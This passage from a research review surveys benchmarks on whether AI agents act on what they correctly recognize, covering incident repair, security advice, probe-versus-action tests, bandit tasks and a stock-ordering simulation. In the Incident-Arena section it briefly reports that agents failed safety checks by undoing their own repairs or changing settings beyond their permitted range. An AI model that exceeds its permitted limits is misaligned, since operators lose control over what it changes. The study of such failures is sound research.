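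The software around the model may affect the size of this gap. Stratus and Claude Code both used Sonnet 4.6, but Stratus less often failed to make the repair after a correct diagnosis. Clark and colleagues attribute Stratus's high repair rate to a feature that lets it undo a failed repair and try again. The comparison is imperfect because the two agents correctly diagnosed different sets of failures.

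In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap. They gave models the records of 302 failures in a demonstration web shop and asked each model to name the faulty service and the type of fault, then choose a repair and its target. Even the five models that could look up related information chose an invalid repair for 39.5 to 62.0 percent of the failures they had diagnosed correctly.

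Much of that gap seems to come from what the researchers required in an answer. In 96 of the failures, the fault was in the domain name system, which services use to find one another. None of the five models produced a valid plan for these, often because the plans left out a required detail about the affected connection. Excluding those 96 failures would raise the overall share of valid plans from 37–60 percent to 54–88 percent.

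Qi and colleagues also tested a fixed rule that prescribes one standard repair for each type of fault. Given the correct diagnosis every time, the rule produced a valid plan for only 59.9 percent of the failures, about the same as the best model. A diagnosis in this study consists of a service and a fault type, which is often not enough to determine the repair.

The researchers then tried one model's plans on a live system, and all 146 plans they had already rated valid restored the service. But they counted a recovery only if the plan was on their list of valid repairs, so the trial can't show whether some of the 156 rejected plans would also have worked. *SREGym*'s smaller figures are therefore better evidence of how often agents fail after a correct diagnosis.

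A correct diagnosis may also be partly a guess. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 named the right cause without gathering all the evidence needed to confirm it in 33.1 percent of cases on one application and 29.4 percent on another. An agent that guesses the cause correctly may know too little to repair it, and a test that judges the diagnosis only by the name of the fault would count the failed repair as a gap between recognition and action.

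### Repairing in time and knowing when to stop

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a continuous stream of faults. About 60 faults arrived over an hour, with roughly six active at a time, and the agent got a turn of up to 110 seconds every two minutes. The best system located 49.1 percent of the faults but repaired only 1.7 percent. No system repaired more than 2.4 percent.

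The time limit partly explains this. Each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes before the researchers removed it, and later repairs did not count. A simple rule-based program without a language model located 36.4 percent of the faults, and it too repaired only 2.4 percent, so the low repair rate was not specific to language models. In shorter runs with only five faults, one agent completed every stage from alert to repair for 16.7 percent of the faults, but for none in the full runs.

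Some agents did waste time. In one run, Claude Code identified the affected service but then tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the system rejected. It found the right repair, rolling back to an earlier version, only two minutes before the fault ended automatically. A real fault would not have ended on its own, so this would have been a slow repair rather than a failed one.

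*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models an hour for each of 20 tasks, on systems such as an online store and a workplace chat application. The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 64.3 percent of its attempts. The study recorded whether an agent took all the actions in a reference solution, but did not grade diagnoses.

Agents completed the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but only 59 percent passed. In 340 of the failures, the only problem was that the service had not recovered when the researchers measured it. Sometimes a restart was still in progress, but more often the agent had not cleared damage left by the fault, such as duplicate records. In another 329, the agent failed a safety check, often by undoing its own repair or changing a setting beyond its permitted range. Agents that made further changes after completing the reference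 solution passed 53 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for those that made none.

These agents had probably found the fault, and they had taken the right actions. Many of them misjudged whether the system had recovered, so their recognition error was about the result of the repair rather than the cause of the fault. More reasoning did not clearly help. Across eight models, the success rate rose from 39.2 percent at the lowest reasoning setting to 43.8 percent at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance.

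People can do much better on some of these tasks. Fu and colleagues cite a database benchmark, DBA-Bench, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of the systems, compared with 17.9 percent for the best automated method. That comparison covers the whole job, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from poor diagnoses and how much from poor repairs.

### Who grades the advice

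A program can test a repair because a working service behaves in measurable ways. In *Incident-Arena*, the test program keeps sending requests for three minutes after the agent finishes and measures delays and errors. It also checks that protected data is intact and that the repair survives a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault. It accepts any repair that passes these checks, as long as the agent stayed within its permitted limits.

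Security advice is harder to test because nobody carries out most of the advice that models write in these studies, and many measures can be reasonable against the same attack. Even when a team follows the advice and no further damage occurs, the attacker might have stopped anyway. In the pharmacy example, a program could check whether the server was isolated, but not whether isolating it was worth $120,000. Researchers therefore mostly have people or other models grade the advice.

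*LLM-based Multi-class Attack Analysis and Mitigation Framework in IoT/IIoT Networks* (Ikbarieh, Gupta and Mahalal, 2025) compared two models from the first half of 2025, ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on 13 types of attack against internet-connected devices. The researchers and eight judge models graded each response on its analysis of the attack and its suggested countermeasures, and ChatGPT-o3 did better on both. The judges were not told which model had written a response, but they included ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which come from the same companies as the two tested models.

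A separate classifier had already detected the attack, so the prompt named and described it. The study therefore shows which model's advice the graders preferred, but not whether either model could recognize an attack and then recommend the right response.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Threat Detection in IoT Security Logs*, Tejero-Fernández and Sánchez-Macián (2025) had models detect attacks and recommend countermeasures. They scored detection by accuracy and F1, and the recommendations by their similarity in wording and meaning to reference text. These scores are not comparable, because a sensible countermeasure can score poorly if its wording differs from the reference text, and a harmful one can score well if its wording is close. The researchers had also trained the models on a set of countermeasures for each type of attack, so a model that identified the attack correctly only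 had to reproduce the matching text.

Neither study supports the claim that models recognize attacks better than they advise on how to respond. To test it, researchers would need to collect a model's diagnosis and advice on the same incident, then carry out the advice on a copy of the system.

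## Testing agents on the facts and the next action

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) ran a test of this kind on agents that do household chores, play text games and serve customers. They took snapshots of tasks partway through and, for each one, asked 18 models several questions about the facts so far and one about what the agent should do next. For the chores and games, they could also use a simulator to see the consequences of a wrong action.

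### Choosing from a list without writing

Seventeen of the models are fast systems that pick from a list of options without writing out any reasoning. Fourteen are decision models, like those Demir tested on legal citations, and return a probability for each option. Their developers call them "System One" models, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. The other three are ordinary open language models. Li and colleagues switched off these models' reasoning and calculated how likely each model was to give each option as its answer.

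The eighteenth model, GPT-6.1, reasons before it answers and served as a reference. It took a median of 2.3 seconds per snapshot, compared with 0.2 seconds for Jev, and cost about 73 times as much. Speed and cost matter for an agent that may have to choose hundreds of actions. But when a fast model chooses badly, there is no reasoning to show whether it misunderstood the situation or understood it but chose the wrong action. The factual questions were meant to separate these two explanations.

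### Facts and actions on the same states

Each snapshot, or state, contains the agent's goal, its actions so far and their results, any rules it must follow, and every action it could take next. The study's main comparison uses 19,663 states. Almost half come from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and most of the rest come from a cooking game, a navigation game, and customer service for an airline and a shop.

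For each state, the models answered factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded, what the agent was holding, or whether company policy allowed a refund. They answered each factual question and the question about the next action separately, so no answer could influence another. In the simulators, a program worked out the correct actions from what the agent had seen so far. It counted the first step of any shortest plan as correct, so a state could have several correct actions.

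Each state had one of four outcomes, depending on whether the model answered all the probes correctly and whether it chose a correct action. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Share of states | Kev-9B | Jev | Eikos-27B | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts right, action right | 41.6% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| All facts right, action wrong | 18.4% | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.3% | 9.9% |
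| A fact wrong, action right | 21.0% | 10.4% | 10.4% | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| A fact wrong, action wrong | 19.0% | 6.4% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| Share of wrong actions with all facts right | 49.2% | 73.1% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 85.2% |

For the six most accurate models, 73 to 85 percent of wrong actions occurred in states where the model had answered every probe correctly. This share tended to rise with accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that reading the state correctly but choosing the wrong action is "the characteristic failure" of strong models.

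GPT-6.1, the stronger model, chose wrong actions less often than Kev-9B, both when it had all the facts right and when it had a fact wrong. Out of every 1,000 states, Kev-9B chose a wrong action 184 times with all the facts right and 190 times with a fact wrong. GPT-6.1 did so 99 and 17 times, respectively. Errors with all the facts right make up a larger share of GPT-6.1's total because they fell by less than half, while errors with a fact wrong fell by more than 90 percent.

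Any model that reads well will tend to have a high share of its wrong actions on states it read correctly. GPT-6.1 answered every probe correctly on 94 percent of states. If its reading had no bearing on its choices, about 94 percent of its wrong actions would fall on those states. The actual figure was lower, at 85 percent, because correct reading went along with better choices. The same holds for the other models in the table.

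A better measure of the gap is how often a model chose wrongly when it had all the facts right. The six most accurate models chose wrongly in 10 to 21 percent of these cases, compared with 30 to 38 percent when they had a fact wrong. Kev-9B chose wrongly on 31 percent of the states where it had all the facts right. By this measure, the gap shrinks as models improve.

A model can still be better at answering the probes than at choosing the right action, or the reverse. Torchcast-27B answered every probe correctly on 86 percent of states, more than any other decision model, but it chose the right action on only 68 percent. On 600 newly generated states from the cooking game, Jev and Gemma both answered every probe correctly, yet Jev chose the wrong action on 30 states and Gemma on 161. On 300 coding states, both always chose the right action, although Jev answered only 85 percent of the probes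 correctly.

### When the facts settle the action

A model can answer every probe correctly and still lack a fact it needs, because nobody asked about it. Li and colleagues give a condition for ruling this out, which anyone can check without running a model. Take all the states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ that have the same goal, the same rules and the same correct answers to the probes. Let G(s) be the set of correct actions in state s. The probes are sufficient for this group if

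G(s₁) ∩ G(s₂) ∩ … ∩ G(sₙ) ≠ ∅

In words, at least one action must be correct in every state of the group.

Suppose an agent has to put a clean mug in a cupboard, and three probes test whether it knows where it is, what it is holding and whether its last action succeeded. It is standing at the counter with the mug in its hand after a successful action. The only correct action is to go to the cupboard if it has already washed the mug, and to the sink if it hasn't. The correct answers to the probes are the same in both cases, so the probes are not sufficient to determine the correct action. A model that answers all three correctly and then goes to the wrong place may have made a recognition error about whether the mug had been washed. A fourth probe about whether the mug is clean would distinguish the two cases.

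Comparing states two at a time is not enough, because every pair can share a correct action even when no action is correct in all of them. This happens when the correct actions are A or B in one state, B or C in another, and A or C in a third.

Researchers can check the condition completely only in small artificial settings. On most of the 19,663 states, the probes may have left out something the choice depended on. So the 17.3 percent of states on which Jev had the facts right and the action wrong include an unknown number of recognition errors that the probes missed.

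The models' errors were also concentrated on particular states. On 141 states, all 14 fast systems that performed reasonably well answered every probe correctly but chose a wrong action. If each system's errors had been spread randomly among states of similar difficulty, there would have been no state where all 14 made this error. GPT-6.1 chose correctly on 40 percent of the 141 states. Some of these states may require a hard choice, but the models would also fail together if the probes missed an important fact or the reference action was wrong.

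### Applying rules in order

To rule out missing facts, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 states designed so that the probes were sufficient. Each state has four numbered rules and a default action, and the agent must apply the first rule whose condition is true. The record of events, or trace, establishes eight yes-or-no facts, sometimes reversing an earlier one. Four matter to the rules, and the other four are distractors, each suggesting a plausible action that the rules do not call for.

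Suppose a shop's agent must follow the first rule that applies: send suspected fraud to a reviewer, refund damaged goods, refuse late returns, offer store credit to members, and send everyone else a return label. A member with no sign of fraud reports a damaged item and mentions a new address. The right action is a refund. An agent that offers store credit has skipped an earlier rule, and one that updates the address has acted on an irrelevant detail.

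The models answered the probes about the rules almost perfectly, but several were much worse at choosing the next action when given the full trace than when given a list of the facts.

| What determined the action | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 79.1% | 79.7% |
| Full trace plus the four irrelevant facts | 75.1% | 70.5% |
| Full trace plus the four relevant facts | 97.4% | 96.7% |
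| Full trace plus the model's own answers | 96.8% | 95.5% |
| List of all eight facts, no trace | 100% | 99.4% |
| Code applying the rules to the model's own answers | 99.6% | 98.7% |

Jev could extract each fact from the trace and could apply the rules to a list of facts, but it chose the wrong action about a fifth of the time when it had to do both at once. In nearly all of its 251 errors, it had answered the probes about the four relevant facts correctly. It skipped an earlier rule 125 times, followed a distractor 103 times and used the default 23 times. It never applied a rule whose condition was false.

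Jev's answers to the separate probes were so accurate that they could be used to correct most of its wrong choices. Adding those answers to the trace raised its score to 96.8 percent. Using ordinary code to apply the rules to the answers raised it to 99.6 percent, and the same method brought every system the researchers tried to at least 96 percent. The code-based method works only because the rules are explicit enough to program.

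The researchers also rewrote the traces to find out what had gone wrong. Moving the relevant evidence to the end of the trace raised Jev's score by 8 to 11 points, and removing the distractors raised it by 8. Neither change helped as much as a list of the facts, which suggests that Jev's main difficulty was gathering scattered evidence. Removing the distractors raised the score of Clef-27B, another decision model, by 33 points, so that model was mostly choosing actions that the rules did not call for.

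Not all fast systems have this weakness. Gemma scored 99.1 percent from the full trace, and four of the decision models scored between 95 and 98 percent. SimpleJev-27B scored only 55.1 percent, although it made no errors when given just the list of facts.

GPT-6.1 scored 92.8 percent from the full trace and 100 percent from the list, but the gap had a different cause. It had answered all four relevant probes correctly in only 26 of its 86 errors. In the other 60, it had misread at least one fact, and adding its own answers to the trace barely helped because they contained the same mistakes. This test best separates misreading from bad choices, and most of the strongest model's errors on it were misreadings. The pattern was reversed on the 19,663 states, where the probes may have missed relevant facts.

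Even here, a correct answer to a probe does not prove that the model had the fact available when it chose an action. A probe such as "Did the item arrive damaged?" points the model to one part of the trace, while the question about the next action leaves it to find all four facts itself. *Composition Collapse* (2026) similarly warns that one correct answer to a knowledge question does not guarantee that a model can produce the same fact in the middle of a longer problem. Jev may therefore have failed to find the damage report while choosing, rather than found it and ignored it. Supplying the list of facts would fix either problem.

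### Known facts that models fail to combine

The same difficulty appears when the final question is about a fact rather than an action. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Jev logs of people joining and leaving projects. Jev always answered correctly when they asked what had happened to one person on a given day. When they asked which projects the person belonged to at the end, its accuracy fell as soon as it had to combine two changes. With 16 changes, its accuracy was between 53 and 80 percent, depending on the log's length.

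The entries about other people caused most of the errors. When the researchers deleted them, Jev combined all 16 changes without error. When they moved the person's own entries to the end and replaced everyone else's with passages from essays, Jev scored 99 percent, so the length of the log did not cause the errors. Telling Jev to think step by step made no real difference, since it cannot write out any steps. On questions with several changes, Qwen3.8-27B answered 77 percent correctly in a single pass and 96 percent when it could write out its reasoning.

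Knowing which projects someone belongs to is recognition, and Jev failed at it much as it failed to apply the shop's rules. Some apparent gaps between recognition and action may therefore come from the number of facts a question requires, since a typical probe tests one fact, while a choice of action often depends on several. Researchers could check this by comparing how well a model chooses an action with how well it answers a factual question that requires the same facts.

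Yang and colleagues also found that a summary can mislead a model. When they added one that left out the latest change, Jev followed the summary on 61 to 100 percent of the questions that offered the outdated answer as an option, even though the log contradicted it. Jev's confidence did not reveal these errors. Adding a model's own answers, as Li and colleagues did, therefore helps only when those answers are right.

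Researchers had measured a similar failure in earlier language models, which could sometimes answer each part of a question but not the whole. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) uses questions such as what year a book's author was born. A model may correctly give the author's name and birth year when asked for each separately, but give the wrong year when asked the combined question.

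The researchers counted how often models got the whole question wrong after getting both parts right. For Meta's Llama 3 models, the rate fell from 72 percent for the smallest to 39 percent for the largest. It was 49 percent for GPT-4o and 18 percent for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that reasons before answering. These models are now old, but among them neither size nor reasoning removed the gap.

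Newer models combine facts better than older ones, even without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of these two-step questions correctly, compared with 9.7 percent for GPT-4. On four-step questions, every model tested did little or no better than chance. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning directly, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its score.

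Size and training data seem to matter a lot. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models trained from scratch with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models read three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then had to give a birth year that required combining two of these facts. Even the largest model barely did better than guessing among the three years.

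Writing out the steps does not always solve the problem. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 61 mostly open models on everyday tasks that combine common sense with one calculation. In one task, an agent has to mop the floors where possible in a tiled kitchen of 3.5 by 4 meters and a carpeted bedroom of 4.5 by 5 meters. The agent has to recognize that only the kitchen can be mopped and then calculate its area, which is 14 square meters.

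The models, which wrote out their reasoning, solved both parts separately in nearly 75 percent of cases but solved only 42 percent of the combined tasks (both figures are medians). People with no special training did about equally well either way, solving both parts in 79 percent of cases and the combined tasks in 83 percent. Among 16 models that Alazraki and colleagues examined more closely, about three quarters of the failures on combined tasks came where the model had solved both parts separately. There was almost no such gap on two older sets of questions, one on general knowledge and one on arithmetic. Mixing two kinds of reasoning therefore seems to have caused more trouble than the number of steps. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not show how current ones would do.

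### Choosing the next sub-goal

Supplying facts helped much less with household chores, which have no numbered rules. Li and colleagues first took 2,783 states from all parts of the benchmark and supplied the correct answers to the probe questions. For most fast systems, this raised the share of correct actions by only 3 to 7 points, and adding the questions alone produced part of that gain.

They then wrote more useful probes for 644 household states. These covered facts a planner would need, such as where the agent had last seen each object, which places it had not searched, and whether it had already washed or heated the object in its hand. They also asked for the next sub-goal, such as searching for an object, fetching it or putting it away.

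| | Jev | Clef-27B | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct actions with nothing added | 71.6% | 80.6% | 77.5% | 95.3% |
| Change after adding the correct facts (points) | +5.3 | +0.9 | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| Change after adding the correct sub-goal (points) | +16.3 | +5.9 | +6.4 | +0.9 |
| Change after adding both (points) | +21.3 | +5.1 | +8.7 | +1.9 |
| Correct answers to the sub-goal question | 66.8% | 89.1% | 79.5% | 35.2% |

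Jev answered nearly all the factual questions correctly. Telling it the facts again helped only a little, while telling it the next sub-goal helped three times as much. Li and colleagues conclude that its remaining errors on household tasks are planning errors.

The comparison favors the sub-goal, however, because the researchers derived the correct sub-goals from the correct actions. If the right action is to put a mug in the cupboard, the sub-goal is "place," which eliminates most of the wrong options on the list. Unlike the facts, which leave all the planning to the model, the sub-goal reveals part of the answer, so it would help even a model that could plan.

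Jev's own answers are better evidence. In 41 percent of its 183 errors, it got all the facts right but named the wrong sub-goal, which fits a failure to plan. In another 37 percent, it got both right when asked separately but still chose a wrong action. Giving Jev its own answers about the facts and sub-goals raised its score by 6.4 points, less than a third of the gain from giving it the correct ones.

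This explanation fits other models less well. GPT-6.1 named the listed sub-goal in only 35 percent of states but chose the right action in 95 percent, so it evidently does not choose actions using the sub-goals as the researchers defined them. Clef named the right sub-goal more often than any other model, but its own answers did not help it.

Extra facts can make choices worse. In some states, the agent had seen one object it needed but not another. Giving Gemma a correct list of facts, which included the places it had not searched yet, led it to go searching instead of fetching the object it had already seen. Its accuracy on these states fell from 66 to 34 percent.

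### Noticing a change and acting on it

Li and colleagues also edited single details to see whether the models' choices changed with them. In customer service, they edited one field of a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. For example, if an airline allows changes to standard tickets but not to its cheapest ones, editing the ticket type would change what the agent should do. For comparison, they also edited a field that didn't affect the required action.

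Jev, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B answered every probe about the edited records correctly. But on 83 matched sets of records, they changed their action after a relevant edit only 22 percent (Clef) to 57 percent (Qwen3.8-27B) of the time. Eikos-27B did best, at 72 percent, and never changed its action after an irrelevant edit.

This is stronger evidence of a gap than the overall error counts, because the two versions of a record differed in only one field and the models had read that field correctly. But a model could also keep the same action because it had already chosen the wrong one for the original record. For example, it might reply to the customer in both cases instead of making the required change. Decider-chat-31B never chose the required action on these records, so the researchers left it out of this comparison.

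The models usually responded to new information. When told that a cooking game's rules differed from the usual ones, Jev, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B followed the new rules in 90 to 99 percent of states. In the household simulator, Clef and Gemma changed their choice after more than 90 percent of relevant edits, and Jev did so after 71 percent. Removing the agent's history from household states that depended on an earlier observation cut Jev's accuracy from 87 to 14 percent, so Jev had been using that history.

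### How many of the errors were real

When Li and colleagues replayed the actions counted as wrong in the simulators, they found that between 5 and 42 percent of a model's wrong actions were as good as the reference action, depending on the model and the environment. Among the errors GPT-6.1 made with all the facts right, 34 percent were optimal in the household simulator, 64 percent in the navigation game and 96 percent in the cooking game. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, because the replay tests only an action's outcome. Still, many of the 85 percent of GPT-6.1's wrong actions that followed a correct reading of the facts did no harm.

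The scoring penalized caution in customer service. GPT-6.1 chose the correct action in 71 percent of these states, the lowest score among the six most accurate models, though it scored highest of the six everywhere else. When the reference action was to use a tool, usually to make a change the customer had just confirmed, GPT-6.1 replied to the customer instead in 16.7 percent of cases. Four other strong models did so in 3 to 7 percent. In another 5.3 percent of cases, GPT-6.1 first looked something up again. These two behaviors account for 80 percent of its customer service errors.

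The reference actions came from conversations that ended successfully, which shows that acting immediately worked but not that checking first would have failed. An extra confirmation takes a customer a few seconds, while a wrongly canceled flight could cost hundreds of dollars. If the flight costs $300 and the customer would pay 50 cents to avoid the delay, checking is worthwhile if it prevents a mistake more than once in 600 times. Still, an agent that never stops asking is of little use, and a customer who has just confirmed a change may find a second confirmation annoying.

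Other faults in the scoring made the gap look smaller. In 303 household states, the reference answer to the question about the agent's location was wrong, so a model that read the text correctly could not count as having all the facts right. When these states and some similar ones were left out, the share of Gemma's household errors made with all the facts right rose from 81 to 88.5 percent.

The order of the options may also have affected the results. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that Jev and similar models changed many of their correct answers to wrong ones when the same options appeared in a different order. Li and colleagues kept the order fixed in their main comparison and did not analyze the effect of changing it. Some wrong choices may therefore have had little to do with the models' grasp of the facts or their planning.

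In the household simulator, between 86 and 90 percent of the fast systems' wrong actions added at most one step to the shortest way of finishing the task. But this figure applies only if the agent makes no further mistakes. In Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Jev chose every action from start to finish and completed only 35 percent of the household tasks. It often repeated actions that had no effect, and when that happens, an error that would otherwise add one step can make the agent fail the whole task.

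## Agents that state the right course and take another

Li and colleagues asked about the facts and the next action separately, so a correct answer about the facts did not prove that the model had them available when it acted. When an agent writes out its reasoning before each step, its judgment and action appear in the same response, so readers can check whether the action follows from the judgment.

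### Game agents

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), often cited in research on the knowing-doing gap in agents, tested language models on games. Models playing the dungeon game NetHack often died from eating rotten food. Yet when the researchers asked in a separate conversation, the models correctly answered that rotten food could kill.

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure within a single run. In the first room of a Zelda game, every model noted that the door was at the bottom of the screen, then kept pressing "down" wherever its character stood. A character that isn't lined up with the door has to move sideways first. The models may have located the door but not their own character, which would be a recognition error. They often misread the screen, and in another game one of them used up all its ammunition on an enemy that was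 already dead.

### Computing a rule and ignoring the result

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the gap in a task where a formula gives the next action. In a bandit task, named after slot machines, a player chooses among several buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own average. The player doesn't know these averages and has a limited number of presses to collect as much reward as possible. Pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far brings a decent reward now, but pressing a different one might reveal a better button.

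The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, balances the two by giving each button a score:

Score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of that button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player learns more about the button. The bonus is infinite for a button the player has never pressed. The player always presses the button with the highest score.

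Suppose there are three buttons and the player has made ten presses.

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Blue | 3 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Green | 0 | – | infinite | infinite |

The rule picks green. If green gives a reward of only 0.20, its score is still 2.39 because one press is weak evidence of its average reward, so the rule picks it again.

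Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, to write down the rule, calculate the scores and act on them in the same response. The model played 64 games of 50 presses each. The researchers counted a calculation as correct if it ranked the right button first, even if the numbers were slightly off.

The model's calculations were correct in 87 percent of steps. In 58 to 67 percent of those steps, depending on how one reads the paper's figures, it still made what the researchers call the greedy choice, pressing the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. It followed the rule in only 21 to 24 percent of them. In one response, when it had tried only the blue and green buttons, the model wrote that all the others had infinite scores and that it would explore them later. It then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed it.

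The model could make a greedy error only while at least one button was untried. Once it had tried every button, the best of the tried buttons was also the best overall, so choosing it counted as following the rule. The model therefore mainly failed to try new buttons, rather than being generally unable to act on its own calculations. In another experiment, the researchers made models try every button once at the start of the game, and Gemma 2 27B then did almost as well as UCB.

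Greedy choices didn't always lead to worse results. In games with 20 buttons and 50 presses, Gemma 2 27B and the smaller 9B version lost less reward than UCB, which has to use its first 20 presses to try each button once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the games being short. A model that breaks a rule it was told to follow has still disobeyed, but it may not have made a bad choice.

The researchers then trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Both lost less reward after training, and in games with ten buttons, the 2B model tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from about 50 to 70 percent. Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured that gap only in the 27B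 model, which they did not train this way.

The 2B model also learned to choose about as well as the UCB rule when the researchers trained it on examples of the rule's choices. This held whether or not the examples included the calculations, so a model can evidently learn to act on a rule without stating it.

### Planning before acting

When small models answer questions about scientific papers, they often work out that the answer is probably in a different section, then repeat the same search anyway. To prevent this, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to draft a plan and then follow it. They ran a three-button version of the test on the model before and after training.

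In the bandit test, the model again calculated and chose in the same response. When its reasoning identified the right button, it pressed that button 50.3 percent of the time after training, up from 41.6 percent.

This is weak evidence of a smaller gap, because the model's reasoning was correct in only 13.7 percent of steps before training and 16.5 percent after. A random choice among the three buttons would be right about a third of the time, so many of the responses probably contained no usable calculation. The model both reasoned correctly and pressed the right button in 5.7 percent of steps before training and 8.3 percent after. The training also combined imitation of a larger model with reinforcement learning, so the bandit test can't show how much of the improvement came from drafting plans.

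After training, the model needed 31 percent fewer steps on its main task than a version trained only by ordinary imitation, and it answered slightly more questions correctly. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a narrower knowing-doing gap, though a model could also save steps by searching better.

*Bridging the Gap between Theory of Mind and Action in LLMs* proposes a similar remedy for social situations. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want. On the paper's benchmark of cooperative and competitive scenarios, ToMA, it reports that models can infer another party's state of mind correctly but choose an action that doesn't fit it. The remedy is to have the model analyze the others' mental states and then decide, in one sequence. But Gemma 2 27B also wrote its analysis first in the bandit test, so this order doesn't guarantee that the action will follow from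 the analysis.

### Managing stock for 26 weeks

A bandit task has a simple rule and one kind of uncertainty. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) tested newer models on a longer task, in which an agent orders stock for an electronics importer. The agent cannot directly see six conditions: demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of a shipping canal. Each week, it sees imperfect signs of them, such as how long ships are waiting at the port, and places an order.

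The order form requires a written explanation, so the agent states its belief in the same step in which it acts. A separate language model then identifies which of the six conditions the explanation describes as a problem.

Sea freight costs $4 per unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and takes one. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20. The agent can also pay for extra information or an inspection, or lock in the current freight price.

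To measure how well an agent used the weekly signs, Deb and Krishnan compared its total cost with that of two computer programs. The first ignores the signs and always restocks to the same level. The second uses the signs to update the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and chooses the cheapest option. It never sees the hidden conditions themselves. The skill score is

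Skill = (cost of simple program − cost of agent) / (cost of simple program − cost of second program)

An agent that does no better than the simple program scores 0, and one that matches the second program scores 1. In one scenario, the simple program spent $9,101, the second program spent $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Compared with the simple program, Claude saved $562 and the second program saved $2,169, so Claude's skill score was 562/2,169, or 0.26.

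Four models each went through 50 scenarios once. The last two columns of the table cover weeks when at least one condition was truly bad.

| | Hidden problems named | Average delay (weeks) | Skill score | Ran out of stock, problem named | Ran out of stock, problem not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
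| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

The models were about equally good at naming problems, but their costs differed greatly. Grok and DeepSeek named problems slightly faster than the other two, but on average they did worse than a program that ignored every sign of a problem.

Running out of stock after naming a problem doesn't necessarily show that a model failed to act. In scenarios with long port congestion, models ran out in 34 to 43 percent of the weeks in which they had named a real problem. But all four models ran out more often when they had named a problem than when they had missed one. Deb and Krishnan suggest that severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to withstand. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier, before the problem began.

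Some models overreacted. DeepSeek correctly recognized the canal closure, which lasted only two weeks. It locked in freight prices for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units, although 117 were already on the way and customers bought only about 20 a week. Its skill score for that scenario was −1.45.

Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in the $8,539 scenario. It recognized that the port was congested but stopped ordering by sea because it thought the 104 units in transit were enough. Many of those units were held up by the congestion, and the shelves ended up empty for four weeks, at a cost of $660 to $823 per week. The second program kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared.

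Deb and Krishnan say that neither case involved a failure to detect the problem, and both models did name the right condition. But to order well, an agent also has to predict how long the problem will last and when its goods will arrive, and both models may have predicted these badly. Prediction was easier for the second program, which had the exact probability that each problem would start, continue or end, while the models had only a description in words. Some of the shortfall that Deb and Krishnan attribute to poor action may therefore come from inaccurate predictions.

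The models' scores for naming problems also didn't penalize false alarms. An agent that saw trouble everywhere would name most real problems quickly but waste money on protection it didn't need. False alarms probably weren't Claude's difficulty, since about 90 percent of its air freight orders coincided with a real disruption in the nine scenarios where it did worse than the simple program. Deb and Krishnan give no such figure for Grok or DeepSeek, so false alarms could partly explain those models' poor results.

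Doing nothing about a known problem can also be sensible. GPT-5.4, which had the highest skill score of the four models, never ordered an inspection in 63 percent of the scenarios with serious quality problems, even though it named the problems in its explanations. At the worst defect rate, 6 percent, a batch of 20 units contains about 1.2 defective ones. Reworking them costs $18 and an inspection costs $40, so inspecting a small batch saves money only if the defects would also lead to lost sales.

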